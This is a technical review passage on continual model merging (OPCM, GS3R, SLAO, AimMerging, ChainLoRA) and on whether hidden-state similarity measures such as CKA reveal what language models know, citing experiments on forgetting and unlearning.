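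Chained training escapes this arithmetic. The new model is now Mₖ₋₁ + δₖ, where δₖ is the change made by the latest round of tuning, so

Mₖ = (1 − a)Mₖ₋₁ + a(Mₖ₋₁ + δₖ) = Mₖ₋₁ + aδₖ.

With chaining, the merge scales down only the newest change and leaves older ones at full size, which protects the weights that later tasks don't change. Tuning on a later task can still erase earlier abilities, however. Suppose a weight is 0 in the base model, task A moves it to 0.6, and a is 0.5. If training on task B doesn't change this weight, an independent expert for B has it at 0, and the merge reduces A's change to 0.3. A model chained from A keeps it at 0.6, and so does the merge. But if training on B moves the weight to −0.2 from either starting point, both designs end at 0.2.

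*Merge before Forget* (Qiao and Mahdavi, 2025) introduces SLAO, a method that maintains a single merged LoRA adapter. After the kth task, SLAO replaces the merged adapter's matrix A with the newly tuned A and moves its matrix B a fraction 1/√k of the way towards the new B. Qiao and Mahdavi compared three starting points for each task's adapter on Llama-2-7B-chat: a fresh initialization, the last merged adapter, and the last tuned adapter before merging.

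| Starting point | Standard, 4 tasks | Large, 15 tasks | SuperNI, 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh adapter | 65.7 | 59.6 | 31.1 |
| Last merged adapter | 80.3 | 74.2 | 34.0 |
| Last tuned adapter | 80.4 | 74.8 | 37.2 |

*Average final score, from Qiao and Mahdavi. The first two benchmarks consist of text classification; SuperNI also includes dialogue, summarisation and question answering.*

Chaining scores about 15 points higher on both classification benchmarks, but this gap overstates its general advantage because SLAO multiplies the accumulated B by only the newest A. When every A starts from fresh random numbers, the older parts of B don't match the newest A. A rule that merged the whole products BA would probably lose fewer points.

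Starting from a merged model has its own drawbacks. *Revitalizing the Beginning* (Wang and Deng, 2026) studied an image model on three groups of 20 classes. After the second group, models merged by three different rules had a much higher loss on that group than the tuned model did, and their hidden states differed from the tuned model's most in the deeper layers. The gradient's direction also changed unusually little along the path from a merged model to the next task's solution. Wang and Deng take this as a sign that learning stalls there, though a steady gradient could also mean an easy path. Existing methods performed up to 6 per cent worse when they could keep only the merged model and the current expert, which suggests that some published results depend on stored task vectors.

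### OPCM

Tang, Yang and colleagues designed OPCM, short for orthogonal projection-based continual merging, for independent experts. It tries to place each new update in directions that the merged model has not yet used much. For each weight matrix, it starts with a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the current merged update:

Mₖ₋₁ − θ₀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the component of the input along one direction, vᵢ, scales it by σᵢ, and outputs the result along another direction, uᵢ. The terms are ordered from largest σᵢ to smallest. OPCM then works as follows.

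1. Find how many of the strongest terms it takes for their strengths to add up to a set share α of the total, which is half in the main experiments.
2. Express the new expert's update in the same directions and delete the parts that read from or write to those strongest ones.
3. Delete any remaining part that pairs a uᵢ with its own vᵢ. What is left, P(τₖ), is orthogonal to the old merged update, meaning that their entries multiplied together sum to zero.
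4. Add it to the accumulated updates and rescale:

Mₖ = θ₀ + [λₖ₋₁(Mₖ₋₁ − θ₀) + P(τₖ)]/λₖ.

Dividing by the scale λₖ keeps the length of the merged update equal to the average length of the experts' updates. The sum of k orthogonal updates of equal length is √k times as long as each one, so λₖ should be close to √k, and in the experiments it was. With twenty experts, the merged model therefore keeps about 22 per cent of each expert's projected update, compared with 5 per cent under averaging.

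If the old update is (3, 0) and the new one is (1, 2), projection reduces the new one to (0, 2) and the sum is (3, 2). The sum has a length of 3.61 and the two experts' updates have an average length of 2.62, so λ is 3.61 / 2.62 = 1.38. Dividing the sum by λ gives a merged update of (2.18, 1.45), whereas averaging the original updates would have given (2, 1).

The projection can make a new update orthogonal to the sum of earlier updates without making it orthogonal to each of them. For example, the updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) add up to (2, 0). A third update of (0, 1) is orthogonal to that sum but overlaps with both earlier updates. Also deleting the strongest directions reduces such overlap but does not eliminate it.

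All of the original experiments used image classification. Tang, Yang and colleagues merged 8, 14 or 20 experts in three sizes of CLIP, with ten random orders for each setting. With eight tasks on the smallest model, OPCM reached 75.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.5 for task arithmetic, 66.3 for averaging and a mean of 90.4 for the separate experts. OPCM beat the other merging methods in all nine combinations of model and task count. However, tuning one model on the tasks in sequence, without merging, scored higher than OPCM in four of the nine, including all three with eight tasks. Sequential tuning requires the training data, so it is not an option for someone who has only the finished experts.

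OPCM needs no data during the merge. Between merges, it stores only the merged model, the base model and two running values for the scale.

OPCM's results on language models come from later papers and vary widely. It did reasonably well on whole models in the GS3R experiments described below. When Qiao and Mahdavi applied it to LoRA adapters, it scored 60.2 on the four-task benchmark and 50.5 on the 15-task one, far below ordinary sequential tuning. However, they merged the A and B matrices separately, which OPCM was not designed for, so these scores are weak evidence against the method.

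### GS3R

By the tenth merge, OPCM has one matrix containing nine tasks and no way to identify which part belongs to which task. In *Robust and Efficient Continual Model Merging via Global Singular Subspace Separation and Restoration*, Shin, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that this favours the newest task, because the merge treats all the earlier ones as a single task. Projection also distorts the older directions a little more with each merge. Their method, GS3R, stores enough information to undo the last distortion and sort the directions by task before merging again.

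A merge with GS3R begins with an SVD of the new expert's update. Vectors from one task's SVD are exactly perpendicular to each other, but vectors from different tasks usually are not. GS3R collects the strongest vectors of all tasks as the columns of a matrix Û and replaces them with the closest set of perpendicular vectors, U⊥. It also stores a small matrix R, for which

Û = U⊥R.

For example, if two tasks contribute one vector each, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the closest perpendicular pair is (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). Each vector has turned by about 18 degrees. R has 0.95 on its diagonal and 0.32 elsewhere, and multiplying by it turns both vectors back. GS3R does the same for the input directions, V.

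When the next expert arrives, the method follows these steps.

1. Multiply the stored perpendicular vectors by R to restore the earlier directions.
2. Link every pair of restored vectors that are perpendicular to within a tolerance of 0.0001, and use a clustering algorithm to find the densely linked groups. Each group is one earlier task.
3. Give every task, old or new, an equal number of directions and keep its strongest ones.
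4. Make the selected vectors perpendicular again, build the merged update from them, and store the new R matrices.

Step 2 recovered every group correctly when Shin and colleagues tested it on all 73 weight matrices of the smallest CLIP model with 20 tasks, even though it infers task identity from tiny angles and several of the data sets were closely related collections of handwritten characters. The equal split in step 3 limits what restoration can achieve, because a discarded direction cannot be recovered. With a budget of 256 directions, each task gets 32 when there are eight tasks and 12 or 13 when there are twenty.

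On the smallest CLIP model with 20 tasks, GS3R scored 72.7 per cent, compared with 65.7 for OPCM, 68.5 for DOP and 71.0 for NUFILT. DOP and NUFILT are recent methods that run an extra optimisation during each merge. Restoration and sorting depend on each other. Without either, accuracy was 55.6 per cent, no better than the base model. Sorting alone added nothing, and restoration alone raised accuracy to 61.7.

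NUFILT nevertheless beat the basic form of GS3R in seven of the nine vision settings, including all six on the two larger models. With a similar optimisation step added, GS3R beat NUFILT in all nine, but it then needed storage about two and a half times the size of the merged model.

The language results cover eight GLUE tasks on Flan-T5-Base, a small instruction-tuned model from 2022.

| Model | Average score | Storage relative to the merged model |
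|---|---|---|
| Base | 75.7 | |
| OPCM | 80.6 | 1.00 |
| GS3R, all directions | 82.6 | 1.53 |
| GS3R, 64 directions | 83.7 | 1.00 |
| DOP | 83.6 | 1.00 |
| NUFILT | 84.0 | 1.00 |
| Separate experts | 86.4 | |

*Scores on GLUE, averaged over ten task orders, from Shin and colleagues.*

The merging loss for the better GS3R version is only 3.1 per cent, partly because the base model could already do most of these tasks, which left less than 11 points to gain or lose. GS3R with 64 directions recovered three-quarters of that range, and OPCM recovered slightly under half.

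Shin and colleagues also merged four experts of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that accepts images. Under the original scoring, GS3R with 256 directions scored 69.5 and NUFILT scored 66.6. One of the tests required an exact match, and NUFILT's merged models often added a full stop or extra words to a correct answer. With a more tolerant rule for that test, both methods scored 72.7, so the original gap came from answer format.

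GS3R needs no data. Besides the merged model and the base, it stores two R matrices per weight matrix. The size of these R matrices depends on the number of directions, not the number of tasks. For the smallest CLIP model, they take up 170 megabytes with all directions and 19 megabytes with 256 directions. Storing each task's directions separately would have taken up 510 megabytes for eight tasks and improved accuracy by only 0.4 points.

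### AimMerging

OPCM and GS3R repair conflicts between finished experts. With chained training, a method can intervene while the conflict is still forming. *AIMMerging* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) merges repeatedly during training on each task, using two signals to decide when. It keeps 2 per cent of the training examples from earlier tasks, so it is not data-free.

The learning signal is the total absolute change in the weights since the last merge, divided by the number of training steps since that merge. If the signal has mostly risen over the last few merges, the model is learning quickly and the next merge comes sooner, whereas a mostly falling signal delays it. The interval between merges starts at 8 steps and can range from 2 to 128.

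The method detects forgetting by tracking the loss on a sample of the stored examples. A signal fires when this loss rises above twice its average over the first two-thirds of the interval. If the signal fires three times, the merge happens early. If it has not fired by the planned merge time, training continues until it fires or the interval has doubled.

At each merge, the method first trains on the stored examples alone for S/2 steps. It then combines the change from new learning, τ_new, with the change from this rehearsal, τ_past:

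θ ← θ_last + α₁τ_new + α₂τ_past.

Here θ_last is the model at the start of the interval. The weights α₁ and α₂ add up to one and are proportional to the two signals. If the learning signal rose in two of the last three comparisons and the forgetting signal fired once out of a possible three, α₁ is 2/3 and α₂ is 1/3. With these values, a model parameter that started at 0.50, rose by 0.09 in training and fell by 0.03 in rehearsal ends at 0.55. The formula is undefined when learning is slowing and nothing triggers the forgetting signal, because it then divides zero by zero.

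The experiments all use language models, from T5-large with 770 million weights to Llama 2 13B.

| Method | Standard, 4 tasks | Long, 15 tasks | SuperNI, 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential LoRA tuning | 43.7 | 11.6 | 6.4 |
| Replay | 68.8 | 70.9 | 35.4 |
| SAPT | | 76.6 | 41.7 |
| Recurrent-KIF | 78.4 | 77.8 | 43.3 |
| AimMerging | 78.1 | 77.9 | 44.3 |
| Joint training | 80.3 | 81.8 | 50.7 |

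*Average final scores on T5-large, from Feng and colleagues. SAPT replays generated examples, and Recurrent-KIF merges at fixed intervals.*

AimMerging makes much better use of stored examples than ordinary replay does. In a separate test on the 15-task classification benchmark, it scored 77.9 with 2 per cent of the old data, while replay scored 76.1 with 50 per cent. The benefit of choosing when to merge is less clear, since Recurrent-KIF reaches nearly the same final scores with fixed merge times.

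Feng and colleagues emphasise forgetting, where the difference is larger. They measure it by backward transfer, the average change in a task's score between when the model learned it and the end of the sequence. Backward transfer on the same benchmark was −1.8 points for AimMerging and −3.6 for Recurrent-KIF. Adding the forgotten points back to the final averages gives scores on just-learned tasks of about 79.6 for AimMerging and 81.2 for Recurrent-KIF. On SuperNI the figures are 48.0 and 51.1. AimMerging therefore forgot less partly because it had learned less. The Recurrent-KIF scores come from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may also contribute.

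Removing either signal lowered the score by about one point on a single SuperNI task order, from 45.1 to 43.9 without the learning signal and to 44.3 without the forgetting signal. On the 13B model, an epoch took 8.5 minutes, compared with 6.6 for ordinary replay.

### ChainLoRA

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *ChainLoRA* to work without examples from earlier tasks. They argue that making entire updates orthogonal wastes space, because tasks often have something in common. If one task arrived in two halves, strict orthogonality would force the model to learn the same skill again in different directions for the second half. ChainLoRA therefore separates what the tasks share from what is specific to each.

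After tuning an adapter on task i, the method rewrites its update as WᵢPᵢ. The rows of Pᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors that determine which parts of the input the update uses, and Wᵢ contains the coefficients. The next adapter starts with the directions in Pᵢ and a B matrix of zeros. The merged update from all earlier tasks stays active but frozen while the new adapter trains. One penalty discourages the new directions from changing in ways that overlap with the previous ones, and another keeps the coefficients small.

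For the final merge, ChainLoRA uses an SVD of all the Pᵢ to find a shared set of directions, P₀, and rotates it to match the latest task as closely as possible. The merged update for T tasks, leaving out a constant that scales the first term, is

ΔW = [(W₁ + … + W_T)/T]P₀ + Σᵢ ωᵢWᵢ(Pᵢ − P₀).

The first term averages the shared part. The second adds up each task's deviation from it, with a weight ωᵢ that is one half for a task at the average distance from P₀ and lower for more distant tasks. This partly addresses dilution because, with 15 tasks, each contributes a fifteenth of the shared part, which the others also supply, but about half of its own specific part.

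Without the rotation, the average score on the four-task benchmark fell from 80.1 to 55.6, and the score on the 15-task benchmark ended at zero for two of the three task orders.

| Method | Standard, 4 tasks | Large, 15 tasks | SuperNI, 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential LoRA tuning | 76.0 | 68.7 | 22.6 |
| O-LoRA | 77.2 | 73.5 | 25.9 |
| MagMax | 80.3 | 73.4 | 11.2 |
| KnOTS | 68.2 | 59.9 | 32.4 |
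| SLAO | 80.4 | 74.8 | 37.2 |
| ChainLoRA | 80.1 | 75.9 | 33.8 |
| SAPT, with replay | 81.1 | 81.9 | 50.9 |
| Joint training | 80.9 | 78.1 | 45.2 |

*Average final scores on Llama-2-7B-chat, from Yin and colleagues and Qiao and Mahdavi. O-LoRA trains each adapter in directions orthogonal to earlier ones, MagMax keeps the largest change to each weight, and KnOTS aligns adapters before merging. ChainLoRA's 75.9 is the mean of its three orders; the paper prints 75.5.*

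Yin and colleagues describe ChainLoRA as the best replay-free method they tested on the two longer benchmarks. Their comparison leaves out SLAO, which appeared ten months earlier and does better on two of the three benchmarks. The two papers list the same baseline scores. SLAO also stores less, since it keeps one merged adapter and the latest tuned one. ChainLoRA trains with only the latest directions and the merged update, but its final merge needs every task's Pᵢ and Wᵢ, so its storage grows with each task.

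Both remain far behind SAPT on the longer benchmarks. AimMerging scored slightly higher than SAPT on T5-large, so the best results on long language sequences come from methods that rehearse old tasks with real or generated examples. The two sets of experiments are otherwise hard to compare, because sequential tuning scored 11.6 in one and 68.7 in the other on similar tasks.

ChainLoRA's averages also don't show that its final score on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, was zero in both SuperNI orders. Random guessing would get about half the answers right, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

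### Task order

When experts are trained independently, the order in which they are merged has little effect on average accuracy. The experts are the same in every order, so only the merging can vary. Across ten orders on CLIP, the standard deviation of average accuracy was at most 0.5 points for OPCM and 0.7 for the basic form of GS3R. TIES was the exception, with a standard deviation of 10.2 on the smallest model with eight tasks.

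Task order matters more in chained training, because each model's training depends on what came before. ChainLoRA ranged from 74.6 to 77.3 over three orders of the 15-task benchmark and scored 29.8 and 37.8 on the two SuperNI orders. SLAO varied less, from 74.4 to 75.1 on the 15-task benchmark and from 35.7 to 38.7 on SuperNI. Two or three orders are too few to estimate the spread, and the language tasks are also more varied than the image tasks.

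Scores on individual tasks can change a lot even when the average is stable. DOP's average varied by less than two points across task orders in all nine vision settings, but with 20 tasks on the smallest model, the earlier tasks had lost an average of 12.5 points since being merged. Changing the order would mostly change which tasks lost points.

### Longer streams and the supply of directions

Every method performs worse as the stream gets longer. The sets of 8, 14 and 20 image tasks differ in difficulty, so merging loss is a fairer measure than raw accuracy.

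| Method | Smallest CLIP: 8, 14, 20 tasks | Largest CLIP: 8, 14, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 26.7, 26.8, 32.0 | 15.2, 17.0, 24.0 |
| OPCM | 16.5, 19.5, 26.8 | 7.7, 10.6, 18.7 |
| GS3R | 8.5, 11.9, 19.0 | 4.2, 5.8, 11.6 |
| NUFILT | 7.5, 12.7, 20.9 | 2.9, 4.5, 9.4 |

*Merging loss in per cent, calculated from the average accuracies in Shin and colleagues.*

Larger models lose less performance, and Tang, Yang and colleagues suggest this is because they have more room for orthogonal updates. In the language results, however, the larger model forgot more. With ChainLoRA on the 15-task benchmark, average forgetting was 2.7 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 15.4 for Llama 2 13B, although the 13B model still finished with the higher score.

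Whether orthogonal directions run out depends on how many each task needs. The smallest CLIP model represents each part of an image as a vector of 768 numbers, so at most 768 directions can be orthogonal to each other. Shin and colleagues found that capturing 90 per cent of an expert's update, measured by squared size, takes 147 directions on average. At that rate, five tasks would nearly fill the space. With 20 tasks, GS3R can give each one only 38 directions. This is not a hard limit, because tasks can share directions, but a shortage of directions is consistent with the steady losses in the table.

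Flan-T5-Base has vectors of the same length, and each update in its decoder, the part that generates the output, needs only 26 directions. That would leave room for about 29 tasks. The small number of directions needed also explains why GS3R did better on GLUE with 64 directions than with all of them. The surplus directions carried little information and shifted other tasks' useful directions.

LoRA adapters are even further from such a limit. A rank-8 adapter in a layer that takes 4,096 inputs uses 8 of 4,096 directions, so 512 tasks could each have their own 8. Forgetting after 15 tasks must therefore have another cause, most likely that different tasks need the same directions. If so, orthogonality protects the old task by restricting what the new one can learn. Tests of OPCM's α show this tradeoff, with accuracy highest when α is around 0.4 to 0.6 and lower on either side.

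An experiment by Shin and colleagues shows the competition for space. They merged models for eight image tasks, then merged the model for one task, reading house numbers, a second time. Accuracy on house numbers rose from 91.0 to 95.8, but the average over all eight tasks fell from 82.7 to 81.5. When they merged the tasks in another order and repeated a different one, the average rose.

None of these experiments goes beyond 20 tasks, and Shin and colleagues expect interference to eventually become unavoidable in a model of fixed size. One way to avoid this is to let the model grow. *Towards Adaptive Continual Model Merging via Manifold-Aware Expert Evolution* (2026) describes MINGLE, which keeps a separate low-rank module for every task and learns from unlabelled test inputs how strongly to use each one. The updates don't all have to fit into one set of weights, but the model gets larger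 with every task.

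## What similar hidden states do and do not show about knowledge

Most of the sequential methods described so far use only the weights to decide what to keep. But how much one task's update harms another task depends on the hidden states that reach the update, so some researchers compare hidden states directly. In *RECALL*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025) set each layer's merge weights by how similar the models' hidden states are, and they call hidden states "reliable proxies" of learned knowledge. If that is right, a developer could compare what two models know by running the same few texts through both, without any old training data.

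Knowledge can mean at least three things here. A model encodes a piece of information if someone can recover it from the hidden states, usually with a linear probe, a classifier that computes w·h + b from a hidden state h and learns w and b from labelled examples. A model can use the information if its later layers turn it into a correct output for at least some prompts. It performs well on a test if it answers that test's prompts correctly and in the expected form. A model might encode that Canberra is the capital of Australia, produce the name when completing a sentence, and still fail a multiple-choice test that requires a single-letter answer.

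Hidden states are direct evidence only of what a model encodes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the best direction for reading a concept from the hidden states with the best direction for pushing the model's output towards it. It found that the two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, using three models and the concepts of truthfulness and sentiment.

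Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a reasoning problem correctly. The probes were right 66 per cent of the time on other models, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions the probes used changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of the models' predictions, but the probes had captured little information to begin with.

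### Cosine, RBF and CKA

Let x and y be the hidden states of two models at the same layer for the same input. Cosine similarity measures the angle between them:

cosine(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

Cosine similarity ignores the length of hidden states, which is often reasonable because many language models rescale them to a standard length before each layer uses them. But a large component shared by all hidden states can keep the cosine high even when they differ in a way that matters. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, although their second coordinates are opposite.

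The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends on the distance between the vectors:

RBF(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²).

The similarity score ignores the direction of the difference and is extremely sensitive to the width σ. Wang and colleagues set σ to 1 and used Llama-2-7B-chat, whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates. If every coordinate differs by 0.01, the squared distance is 4,096 × 0.0001 = 0.41 and the similarity is 0.81. If every coordinate differs by 0.1, the squared distance is 41 and the similarity is about one in a billion, so a score near zero can result from a modest change as well as a complete one.

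Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced, compares how a whole set of inputs is arranged. The hidden states of n inputs form the rows of a matrix X for one model and Y for the other. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Equivalently, one makes a table of dot products between every pair of inputs for each model, then takes the cosine between the two tables. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that centring removes average offsets and that neither rotation nor uniform scaling changes the score.

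| Change to all of one model's hidden states | Cosine | RBF | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double their length | stays at 1 | falls | stays at 1 |
| Add the same vector to each | usually falls | falls | stays at 1 |
| Rotate them | usually falls | usually falls | stays at 1 |

*Effect on the similarity between the original and the changed hidden states.*

CKA also needs enough inputs. With only two, it equals 1 for any pair of models that distinguish them, because two centred points always lie opposite each other. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random data. When both models have P coordinates and there are N inputs, it reduces to

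CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1).

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) between two sets of pure noise with 4,096 coordinates is 0.995 with 20 inputs and still 0.51 with 4,000. Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version that gives about zero in such cases. Real hidden states are not random noise, but their scores can still be inflated. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones.

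### From similarity to merge weights

To get from similar hidden states to a decision about what to keep, one has to accept three premises:

1. Models that process an input alike have similar knowledge about it.
2. Inputs from the new task reveal what an older model knows.
3. The more similar a model is to the new one, the more weight it deserves in the merge.

Usama and Chang's results count against inferring shared knowledge from similar hidden states. They compared language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Pairs of models that gave different answers had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). CKA was also higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830), though mathematics showed the reverse. It averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict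 whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 in later layers. The models apparently encoded the problems in similar ways and then processed them differently.

The figures don't carry over directly to merging, because these models came from different families and merging uses copies of one base model. Low similarity is also unreliable evidence that models know different things. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models that were trained to have a low CKA with each other but still produced very similar outputs.

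The premise about new-task inputs is weaker still. Suppose a layer receives (1, 0) for sentiment questions and (0, 1) for translation requests. One model passes both on unchanged, while another has the weight matrix

W = [1 0; 0 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both models turn the sentiment input into (1, 0), so cosine and RBF similarity are exactly 1. But the second model turns every translation request into (0, 0). No measure computed on sentiment inputs could detect this, however well designed it was.

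Wang and colleagues assume the old data is gone, so they take their comparison texts from the new task, and the merge needs no data from earlier tasks. This choice is easier to defend when the new data is varied, because varied texts exercise more of what the older models can do. They also found that experts tuned on different tasks stay similar in the lower layers and diverge in the deeper ones. A few texts may therefore be enough to check general language processing in the lower layers, but they are a weaker check of specialised abilities.

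Giving more weight to similar models can work against retention. Suppose we merge a new medical model with an older medical model and a translation model. On medical texts, the older medical model's hidden states will probably be closer to the new model's, so it will get more weight than the translation model. Yet it adds little that the new model lacks, while the translation model is the only one that can translate.

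Similar models may interfere less with each other, which is a reasonable argument that favoring them makes the merge safer. But this argument is about whether the models are compatible, and it doesn't help decide which knowledge is worth keeping. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) also warn, in their survey of model fusion, *From Parameters to Behaviors*, that methods of this kind depend on the calibration data, on matching layers and on a reliable similarity measure.

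### A rotation that changes nothing

There is a simple way to test whether a measure tracks what a model does. One rotates its hidden states and adjusts the next layer to undo the rotation. If Q is a rotation matrix, h becomes Qh and the next layer's weights W become WQᵀ, so that

(WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can rotate the hidden states of an entire transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and obtain an equivalent model. The normalisation step between layers doesn't prevent this. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides a vector by its length, which rotation leaves unchanged. Any separate scaling of individual coordinates has to be moved into the neighbouring weight matrices before the rotation.

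A hidden state h = (3, 4) passed to a layer with the single row W = (2, 1) gives an output of 10. Rotating both by 90 degrees changes h to (−4, 3) and W to (−1, 2), and the output is still 10. The cosine similarity between the original and rotated hidden states is 0, and their RBF similarity at width 1 is exp(−25), or about 10⁻¹¹. By both measures, the model has changed completely, even though it behaves exactly as before. CKA, computed over many inputs, stays at 1.

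CKA is therefore the better guide to what the two models encode, but not to whether they can be merged. Averaging the weights of the original and rotated models, with no normalisation, gives an average hidden state of (−0.5, 3.5) and an average next layer of (0.5, 1.5). The output falls from 10 to 5, although both models were correct and their CKA was 1. Cosine and RBF would have shown the problem, because they detect when two models use different coordinates. Theus and colleagues had to find suitable rotations and reorderings before they could connect independently trained GPT-2 models by a low-loss path.

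Copies tuned from one base probably rarely rotate this much, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reward a wholesale rotation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) provides good evidence for this. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights to separate harmful from harmless requests. The harmless requests included some with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" He then applied each probe unchanged to two descendants of its base, an instruction-tuned model and a model fine-tuned on 800,000 samples curated with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

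The direction from harmless to harmful prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC, the chance that they rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The coordinates had stayed aligned well enough for a fixed classifier to keep working. However, the result covers one broad property, and the probes were partly detecting alarming language. On a second set of prompts, they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the benign requests that sounded harmful.

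Tsatsos also compared the hidden states directly with the base model's, and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 after reinforcement learning and between 0.79 and 0.96 after the DeepSeek-R1 tuning. For two vectors of length 10, a cosine of 0.9998 corresponds to an RBF similarity of 0.98 at width 1, while 0.96 corresponds to 0.02 and 0.79 to less than one in a billion. An RBF kernel of that width would make the DeepSeek-R1 descendants look almost unrelated to their bases, even though a probe trained on the base still works on them.

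### Lost knowledge and lost access

The difference between what a model encodes and how it performs matters most when the model seems to have forgotten something. In 2023, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan found that changing the prompt could bring back abilities that fine-tuning appeared to have removed. The model had kept these abilities but no longer applied them to the usual prompt. Later studies have tested how often seemingly lost abilities remain, and whether the knowledge eventually disappears.

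In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent in the first 150 steps.

To check whether the model still held the facts, they briefly retrained copies of it on questions about half of the original people and tested the copies on the other half. The biographies were invented, so learning one person's birthday could not reveal another's. Accuracy on the second half was still nearly 100 per cent after the first 150 steps of training on the new people and 96 per cent at the end of that training. The model had therefore kept almost all of the facts it seemed to have forgotten, but had lost access to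 them.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, propose that old facts can become hidden when many new facts have something in common, such as answers from the same group of words. Training on these new facts moves the hidden states of old facts in a common direction, which raises the scores of all the new answers together. If an old answer scores 5 and a new one scores 3, a shift that adds 4 to every new answer puts the new one ahead, 7 to 5. The old answer can still score well above the other old answers.

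This pattern appeared in a small transformer trained on invented biographies. At its worst point, the model recalled only 12 per cent of the old facts, but for 86 per cent of them the correct answer still ranked first among the old group of answers. Subtracting the average change in the scores removed the drop in recall.

They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on text about invented people and tracked real facts it had already learned. They removed only the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update.

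| New facts and training step | Old facts: tuned, edited | New facts: tuned, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Invented people, step 80 | 28, 77 | 3, 1 |
| Invented people, step 400 | 38, 70 | 90, 40 |
| Real products, step 80 | 73, 88 | 46, 25 |
| Real products, step 400 | 55, 79 | 100, 66 |

*Recall in per cent, from Palit and colleagues. Recall of the old facts was 87 per cent before fine-tuning.*

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect on the old facts, so the strongest direction was hiding many of them. It also carried much of the new learning, as the drop from 90 to 40 per cent shows. The edit changes the task vector, so a developer could in principle apply it before a merge, but it would be a poor way to protect old facts if the new ones matter as much.

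This mechanism creates another problem for similarity measures. CKA subtracts the average hidden state, so it would not register a shift that is the same for every input, even when that shift makes the model fail. Cosine and RBF similarity would register the shift but would not show whether the facts were erased or only hidden.

However, continued training can eventually erase what a model encodes, not just make it harder to access. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied small models trained on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had six interchangeable forms. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of those forms. The share of removed forms in the models' output soon fell from a half to nearly zero. But when a model read a removed form, its hidden states stayed almost identical to those for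 an equivalent form that remained in use. That similarity began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two processes also respond differently to the learning rate η. In t training steps, a weight moves by about ηt if the steps all push it the same way, but only by about η√t if they vary at random. The time needed for a given change is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. Luo and colleagues found that the loss of output followed 1/η and the loss of encoding followed 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a tenth thus makes the model take 10 times as many steps to stop producing the old forms, but 100 times as many to stop recognising them. A penalty that pulled the weights towards their original values delayed or prevented the loss of encoding, which suggests that repeatedly merging with the starting model might help for the same reason.

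Luo and colleagues saw a similar sequence in a model trained on English and French and then tuned on English alone. It stopped writing in French long before step 100. After about step 100, its hidden states for coherent French sentences became increasingly similar to those for the same sentences with their tokens shuffled, a sign that it was losing the ability to process French. Restoring French to the training data before this change began brought the language back immediately, but relearning was much harder afterwards. Rising similarity was the sign of lost knowledge here, whereas in the grammar experiment it was falling similarity. A similarity score is therefore weak evidence about knowledge unless one knows which inputs a competent model should represent similarly.

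Other work also finds information in hidden states that a model's outputs no longer reveal. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) examined models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular information. Decoders trained on the hidden states could still generate many of the supposedly removed answers, including answers to questions the decoders had not been trained on. In image models, *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) found that a linear adjustment of the hidden states restored most of the accuracy on an old task, though the remaining gap suggested some real loss.

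Such results need careful interpretation because a probe can learn a task that the model no longer knows. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) discusses a warning from van de Ven and colleagues that a successful probe does not by itself show that meaningful knowledge remains. For example, a sentiment probe could learn from general features of words like "dull" and "wonderful" even if the model had lost its trained ability to classify reviews. Zheng and colleagues' test is more convincing because retraining on some invented people could not teach the model the birthdays of others.

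Their experiments also show that surviving knowledge can be hard to recover without old data. Ordinary sequential tuning left accuracy on the old task at 11 per cent. None of the existing methods they tried without stored examples, including model merging, exceeded 22 per cent, while freezing the model's lowest layers reached 44 per cent. The retraining test that revealed the surviving facts used half of the old task's questions, which a developer merging published experts usually does not have.

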